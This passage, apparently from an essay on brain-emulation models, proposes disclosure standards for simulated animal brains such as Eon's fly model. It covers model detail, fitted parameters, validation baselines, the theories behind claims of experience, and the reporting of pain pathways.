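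Models that fall short of candidacy need a simpler disclosure so that outsiders can judge any claim about experience. A developer should state what the smallest simulated part represents, what the model omits, and how the machine stores and updates the model. "A whole fly brain" is much less informative than "127,400 identical point neurons with fixed synapses and no neuropeptides". To assess the hardware, readers also need to know whether each neuron has its own circuit or shares a processor with hundreds of others.

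The developer should then list everything that someone fitted, trained or set by hand, and say what result each choice was meant to produce. For Eon's fly, the list would include the strength of a synapse, the links between output neurons and the body, and the walking controllers. When reporting validation results, the developer should say which version of the model the researchers tested and how well a simple guess or a scrambled network would have done. Results reported without these details can be misleading, as Eon's 91 per cent figure was.

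Anyone who claims that a model has experiences, or that it can't have them, should name the theory behind the claim. For example, "This model is conscious" could become "if experience depends only on how neurons affect one another, this model keeps some of what matters". Critics would then know whether to dispute the theory or the model. The same applies to a developer who rules out experience because the program runs on an ordinary processor.

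Finally, the developer should report whether the model includes neurons or pathways that process pain in the animal, whether any experiment activates them, and for how long and in how many copies. If an experiment doesn't need them, the developer loses little by leaving them silent. Their absence would not rule out every kind of suffering, however, because, as Birch warns, some sentient animals may be unable to feel pain. A model of fear or hunger would need the same disclosure.
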